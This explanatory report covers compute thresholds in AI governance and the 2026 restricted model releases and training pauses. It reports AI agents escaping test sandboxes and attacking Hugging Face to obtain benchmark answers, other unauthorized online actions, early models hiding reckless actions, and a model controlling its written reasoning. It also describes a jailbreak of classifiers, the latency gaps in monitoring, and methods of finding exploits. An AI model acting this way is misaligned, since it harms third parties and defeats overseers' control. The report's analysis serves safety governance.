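A reasoning model can improve its answer by working on it for longer. This takes more inference compute, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. A chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed the model's score in a mathematics competition rising with the compute used on each problem.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examined what this means for compute thresholds. Earlier research had found that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

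effective scale = pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10^24 FLOP and a user then gives it 10,000 times the normal inference compute. Its effective scale is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model pretrained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That exceeds both the EU's threshold and the 10^26 threshold, without any further training. Using the range from earlier research, the result would be between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

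The rule works only for some tasks and up to a point. Longer reasoning helps most with problems that take people a long time, especially if a program can check the answer, and much less with questions that people answer by intuition. The gains from many techniques also level off. Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute, but noted that o3 had used 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off.

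*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the major thresholds don't count compute used for inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, with cloud companies tracking it.

Such a total would mostly measure popularity. A model with a trillion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens per answer (Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model) uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Five billion ordinary answers would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP. A popular chatbot could pass that threshold within days through everyday uses such as homework help. One user who used 10,000 times the usual compute on a single dangerous problem would add only 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. A limit on compute per task would be more relevant, but as Ord points out, it would regulate how people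 use a model instead of which models exist.

Heavy inference also has some safety advantages. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, and a thief who steals the weights still has to pay for the computation. The first model with a dangerous ability might therefore be too expensive for most people to misuse. This protection would not last long. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cancel a hundredfold increase in cost in two to three years.

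In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers should therefore give the model as much inference compute as a well-funded attacker could afford. They also need to repeat the test when that amount rises, even if nobody has retrained the model.

### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns much more easily from these outputs than from raw text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance. It had 40 percent fewer parameters than the teacher and took 3 percent as much compute to train.

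When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the compute count usually covers only the student's training. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this can be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 300 times as much.

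Distillation weakens the case for ignoring small models more than it weakens the case for testing large ones. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but does not by itself take developers beyond what their best teacher model can do. Testing the teacher well therefore gives a good idea of what its students might learn. Distillation also gives a company a reason to train a huge model it never sells. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. If so, the larger model contributed to a more capable one despite its own modest scores.

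Teachers can also improve in a cycle. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The program searched through possible moves to play better than it could without searching, then learned to imitate those stronger moves, and repeated this over 4.9 million games. By the end it played at about professional level without search. If a similar cycle worked for language models in general, a company could improve its internal models quickly between pretraining runs. The EU's count would include much of the computation, but Ord worries that outsiders would not learn how capable the models had become until the company deployed them.

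### Better algorithms and data

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. They improve the design of the model, the training procedure and, perhaps most of all, the selection of training text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

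capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, since models in a family differ in size but share a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

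If an ability takes C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If compute requirements fall sixfold each year, an ability that now needs 10^26 FLOP will need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

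| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Months until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 50× | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 |

All of these rates are plausible. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1- to 50-fold, which is so wide mainly because the Llama families give different values of k. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and nobody knows why they differ. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods for their size, they estimated a gain of about ninefold.

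Newer estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling still vary widely. In February 2026 Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone study, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, including the later stages, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2- to 6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a halving of the required pretraining compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher estimate on the model that reached each capability level with the least compute. The lower figures are probably too low for safety planning because they mostly leave out reasoning training and distillation, which a developer trying to catch up can use.

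The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. Its experiments compare transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older design they replaced. Transformers were about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, they would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but this extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, efficiency gains mostly benefit developers who already have a lot of compute, and small groups would take longer to gain an ability than the table suggests.

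A compute count registers none of this progress.

### Are compute thresholds obsolete?

Ord wrote that inference scaling could break regulation by training compute, and the other three mechanisms add to the problem. Hooker had predicted much of this in 2024. By 2026, even some of Anthropic's leading models were still trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Lowering the threshold as methods improve would not solve the problem for long. If methods became six times more efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years to keep covering an ability that first appeared at 10^26. The lower threshold would include Qwen3-4B, which can run on a laptop. Regulators would have to supervise a very large number of developers, and most of the models would be harmless.

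A compute threshold therefore can't serve as a lasting boundary between safe and dangerous models. It is still useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, because that requires only that more compute improves a model if the method stays the same. GPT-4.5's results confirmed that it does, and pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, according to OpenAI's published loss curve. *Beyond Training* similarly keeps thresholds as a first screen during training and proposes separate rules for what happens afterwards. But the inference that a model below the threshold needs no testing has become indefensible, since R1 was below it by a factor of three.

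### Who reaches an ability first

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that the largest training runs will be the first to produce a new ability. An ability takes the most compute when it first appears, because methods are least efficient then. The first developer also can't use distillation, since no existing model has the ability yet. Smaller developers follow later, after others have had a chance to test for the danger. On this view, a rule that covers only the largest runs would still cover the models in which dangerous abilities first appear.

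The releases of 2024 and 2025 support only part of this argument. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models before GPT-4.5, so the new abilities came first from smaller models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly outperform its rivals. A precaution that applied only to record-size training runs would have missed o1 and GPT-5. A lower threshold, near GPT-4's scale, would probably have covered more of the models that introduced new abilities, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

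The reasoning behind a size trigger still applies if developers extend it to other kinds of compute. GPT-4.5 used more pretraining compute than earlier models, and o3 used more compute per problem, so both entered a range where nobody had tested a model. A company could require extra tests whenever a model sets a record for compute used in pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference on a single task. It would also need a trigger for new training methods, because R1-Zero learned to reason with very little additional compute.

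Testing the first model is valuable partly because others follow quickly. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and R1 scored higher than the preview on Epoch AI's index. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If the first developer finds something dangerous and keeps it secret, governments and other companies lose much of the short time they have to prepare.

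## Companies again restrict access to their newest models (April–July 2026)

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave it to companies and nonprofits that maintain such software, so they could fix the flaws before other developers had a similar model. By July, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models for almost three weeks and had asked OpenAI to launch its latest model to a short list of customers.

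### What is known of Mythos Preview's size

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos Preview set a record for training compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data in general terms but gives no parameter count or compute figure. Outside estimates work backwards from the chips the company probably had. One assumes that Anthropic could use chips performing about 4 × 10^20 operations a second for three months of pretraining, and that 40 percent of this capacity did useful work:

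(4 × 10^20) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That would be about 4,000 times GPT-3's training compute. A similar estimate, based on the memory of newer chips, is around 10 trillion parameters. Both figures are guesses about what Anthropic could have afforded. The first may be far too high, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Mythos Preview may be an exception.

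Scale was probably not the only cause of Mythos Preview's strength. Anthropic combines its models' test scores into one capability index, and it estimated that the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before. The company traced the gains it could explain to particular advances by its researchers.

### An unplanned skill at breaking into software

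A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they reran the experiment.

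That number overstates the danger to Firefox users. According to the system card, the test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed. But Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

In another test, the models tried to crash open-source programs through about 7,000 entry points. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

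To look for unknown flaws, staff put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then worked on different files, reading the code and running the program to test suspected flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found dozens of problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

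One flaw that earlier methods had missed was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The value 65,535 means that the part belongs to no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with so many that one is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a place outside the picture as part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

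Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, and so does Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. This implies that other developers' models may acquire the skill without anyone intending it. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

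The surprise was mostly in the timing. Anthropic already tested its models for cyber skills, but its results for Opus 4.6 were little guide to how well the next model, Mythos Preview, would do. Mythos Preview solved every problem Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, in all ten trials, so the test could no longer measure progress.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

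The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. However, the model was still improving at the largest inference budget the institute tried. In May the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation that the first version had not (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Testers therefore need to repeat their tests when a developer updates a model, even if its name stays the same.

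### A day's review before internal use

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement.

A review before internal use is a good precaution, but a one-day review is unlikely to catch rare behaviour. For example, early internal versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases they seemed to hide what they had done.

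Anthropic says Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model so far but probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

According to the system card, Anthropic applied strong safeguards because the model might help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It thought the model would add less to the danger of new ones, since every plan that participants produced in a trial had critical shortcomings. Anthropic also concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take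 roughly ten times that benefit, partly because researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low overall, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company considered the precaution necessary anyway, and its decision was discretionary, as OpenAI's had been with GPT-2.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access through a program named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms limited the model to cybersecurity work. Classifiers monitored requests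 for misuse but did not block them, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers, such as writing an exploit to show that a flaw is serious.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes it as the first widespread release from this more powerful class of models. The June 2 post had suggested a longer wait, but Anthropic had doubled the staff working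 on cyber safeguards in the month before launch and may have finished them quickly.

### The government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Fable 5's classifiers blocked clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material. The US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock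 a wide range of dangerous abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report can check the claim.

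During the suspension, Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

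The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards.

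### GPT-5.6 Sol and a short list of customers

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organizations. The Next Web (2026) calls Sol the first frontier model that an American company launched under a government-managed access list, and cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access customer by customer.

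Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. The June 2 executive order had called for a framework in which companies could choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a powerful model. But two weeks before Sol's preview, the government had forced a competitor's model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

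Sol's strongest gains were in cybersecurity, which probably explains the government's interest. OpenAI had spent several weeks before the preview attacking and strengthening its own safeguards, and said it would continue testing during the preview. OpenAI's system card reports that on tests with 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Sol shaped its written reasoning as instructed 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its written reasoning may be better able to hide its intentions from people who monitor it, though 1.3 percent is still low.

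Federal agencies evaluated Sol during the preview. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began the public release on July 9, after the administration approved it. OpenAI did not announce a specific fix like Anthropic's new classifier, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the two weeks of testing achieved.

| Model | Trigger | Restricted from | Wider access | Delay | Main change before wider access |
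|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's tests of cyber skills | April 7 | June 9, through Fable 5 | 63 days | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 | Government order after a reported jailbreak | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days | New classifier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same order | June 12 | June 26, for some US organizations | 14 days | Government approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | Government approval |

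The delay for Mythos Preview is measured up to the release of a different model of the same class, because Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

### Meta begins with a small model

Meta took another approach when it released Muse Spark, the first model in a new series, on April 8. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that Meta will use each generation to validate the last before training a bigger one, and that it deliberately made the first model small and fast.

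Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the safety tests that go with this plan. Meta tests a model for risks that include cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It does this before adding safeguards, to see what the model can do, and again afterward, to see how much the safeguards help. Meta says it will deploy a model only if the model meets the company's standards, whether or not it publishes the weights. It also monitors use after release and publishes a report on its tests, including their shortcomings. Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a serious risk of loss of control.

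Meta's full tests matter more than the order in which it trains its models. Increasing size gradually gives a company more chances to notice a problem, but validating a training method on a small model mainly helps predict performance. Anthropic's experience with Firefox also shows that a company may learn little about its next generation of models from the current one.

### What changed since GPT-2

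In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI staged access to their models by user, rather than by model size as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Anthropic also staged access by use, releasing the same model with different safeguards as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic's program for security professionals had three levels of access. OpenAI later limited who could use Astra's cyber abilities.

Releasing a model to selected users first avoids one of the problems with GPT-2's staged release, where experience with a small model was a poor guide to a larger one. Glasswing partners used the powerful model itself. Anthropic could also withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it kept the weights on its own servers.

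The evidence of danger was also much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found flaws in real software, and outside testers confirmed much of its skill. The Decoder still questioned whether the model was too dangerous to release. The British tests leave unclear whether it could break into well-defended networks, but many organizations have weaker defenses, and Anthropic could widen access later.

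A small group of trusted users will not reveal every problem, however. Glasswing partners had little reason to attack the safeguards Anthropic was building for the public, and the government learned of a bypass within three days of Fable 5's release.

### Objections to restricted access

Restricting a model gives its first users an advantage. Several of the Glasswing launch partners are among the world's largest companies, and they could repair their products before smaller competitors could. Anthropic replies that these companies maintain software on which billions of people depend, so repairing it protects others too. This is a good reason to give them access first, but it doesn't justify limiting access to them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need such tools, while Glasswing had reached about 200 organizations by June.

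The objection applies more strongly to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. OpenAI did not disclose Sol's early customers, so outsiders could not check whether the government had chosen organizations that protect important systems or ones it favoured.

The government's legal authority is also unclear. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, and a company can decide whom to sell to, but the order against Anthropic relied on export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of these controls to keep foreign nationals from using frontier models. The controls were poorly suited to the problem because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover.

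Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. The second claim seems right if no company can prevent every jailbreak, as Anthropic believes. In the government's defence, officials had to act before they knew how serious the bypass was, and they could restore access later. That might justify a suspension of a few days, but 18 days is long when many available models gave the same results without the bypass. The White House Accord in September was voluntary and did not settle the legal question.

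On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic still had a lead at that point. In a test on 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one succeeded twice with its developer's own software. Anthropic's lead of several months was a reason to use the time well, and OpenAI's plan to restrict its own model made a hasty public release less likely.

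Restrictions also withhold benefits. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at research and ordinary programming, and the public had to wait two months for a comparable model. Fable 5 then refused some legitimate requests. Anthropic passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users lost less. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards, which substantially reduced false alarms. Blocking only dangerous uses seems better than withholding the whole model, if the classifiers work.

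### How much the head start helped

Defenders found many more flaws. In a May 22 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

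Repairs were slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws there as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 62 percent were real and serious, which implies almost 3,900 in total. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent of those reported and about 2 percent of the estimated total.

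These figures come from the first weeks of the program, and Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days it usually waits before publishing a flaw. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patch. Until users install it, a published patch can help attackers, because Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

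These numbers don't measure how many attacks the head start prevented, but they suggest that it helped large companies that have their own security teams more than it helped volunteer projects. Extra months of restricted access would help volunteers much more if Anthropic and its partners also paid people to check the reports and write the patches.

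## OpenAI holds back its largest training run (July–November 2026)

The access restrictions of spring and early summer 2026 protected the public from people who might misuse a model, but did little about the risk from models used inside the companies, where staff often turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do. In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped from one of these tests and attacked another company. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most advanced models, held back the largest reinforcement learning (RL) run it had planned, and cancelled a release.

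### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-July it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available since July 9. Another was a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

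OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To find the upper limit of their ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off the classifiers that check customers' requests. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI says they were fixated on solving the benchmark and went to extreme lengths to do it.

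*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped the test environment and hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI discovered them on July 20 and shut them down. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the break-in when OpenAI's staff contacted it. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorized actions online, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

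OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, Sol was more dangerous when used inside OpenAI than when used by customers.

### Astra and the first pause

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also stopped RL on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks, starting in late July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

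A second reason for caution came from Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, explains that the company had decided the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's cyber abilities. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

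- It finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and builds working exploits for them without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Anthropic had applied the same standard to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, had allowed it to release Mythos Preview in April.

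On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and announced that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. In the meantime, it would use smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved and check that its safeguards worked. Many other jobs involving Astra were also waiting for staff to move them to more secure computers.

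### Monitoring the training runs

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier RL runs and models its own staff were using, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training run and test in which a model could use tools. After the attack, it required monitoring for all RL training and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

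In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These check the model's actions, and its reasoning where available, for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for an hour, which is a long time because it can try many things a minute.

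OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Monitoring would add only about 5 percent to the compute for a whole training run, because generating a token takes 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter that RL uses for it. The increase in chip time would probably be larger, since chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. An evaluation involves no training, so monitoring it would add the full 20 percent.

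### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI restarted the large RL run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra gained control far more often than Sol while writing much less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack. Security experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

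These results are strong, but they don't obviously cover "many" important systems, as the first part of the definition requires. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading. Astra also had the access during testing that OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders, so the tests measure what the model can do without the ordinary restrictions.

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not do what Sol and the prototype had done in July. It placed tempting targets in the security infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused to let it take an action.

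The difference between 56 percent and none is too large to be luck, but a score of zero does not rule out rare attempts. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which would mean dozens of attempts among thousands of agents. The company had also written this test in response to a well-known incident, and a model that recognized the situation might behave better than usual. OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use.

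Astra also resisted misuse better than Sol, refusing 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with Sol's 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten such prompts would still get at least one answer about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore also relied on other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky.

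OpenAI decided that these safeguards were good enough for a conditional release of Astra. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue program. Everyone else would get a version that refused more requests. A monitor would watch for unauthorized actions in ordinary use and could stop a task. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user could then review the action and let the task continue, but in the API, the task would end. The company expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security.

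### A second escape

On September 20 an agent in a training run reached the internet again. Its task was to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

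OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, which it announced on September 25. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact access the internet, and although monitoring worked as assumed, it gave little protection because detecting a problem did not stop it.

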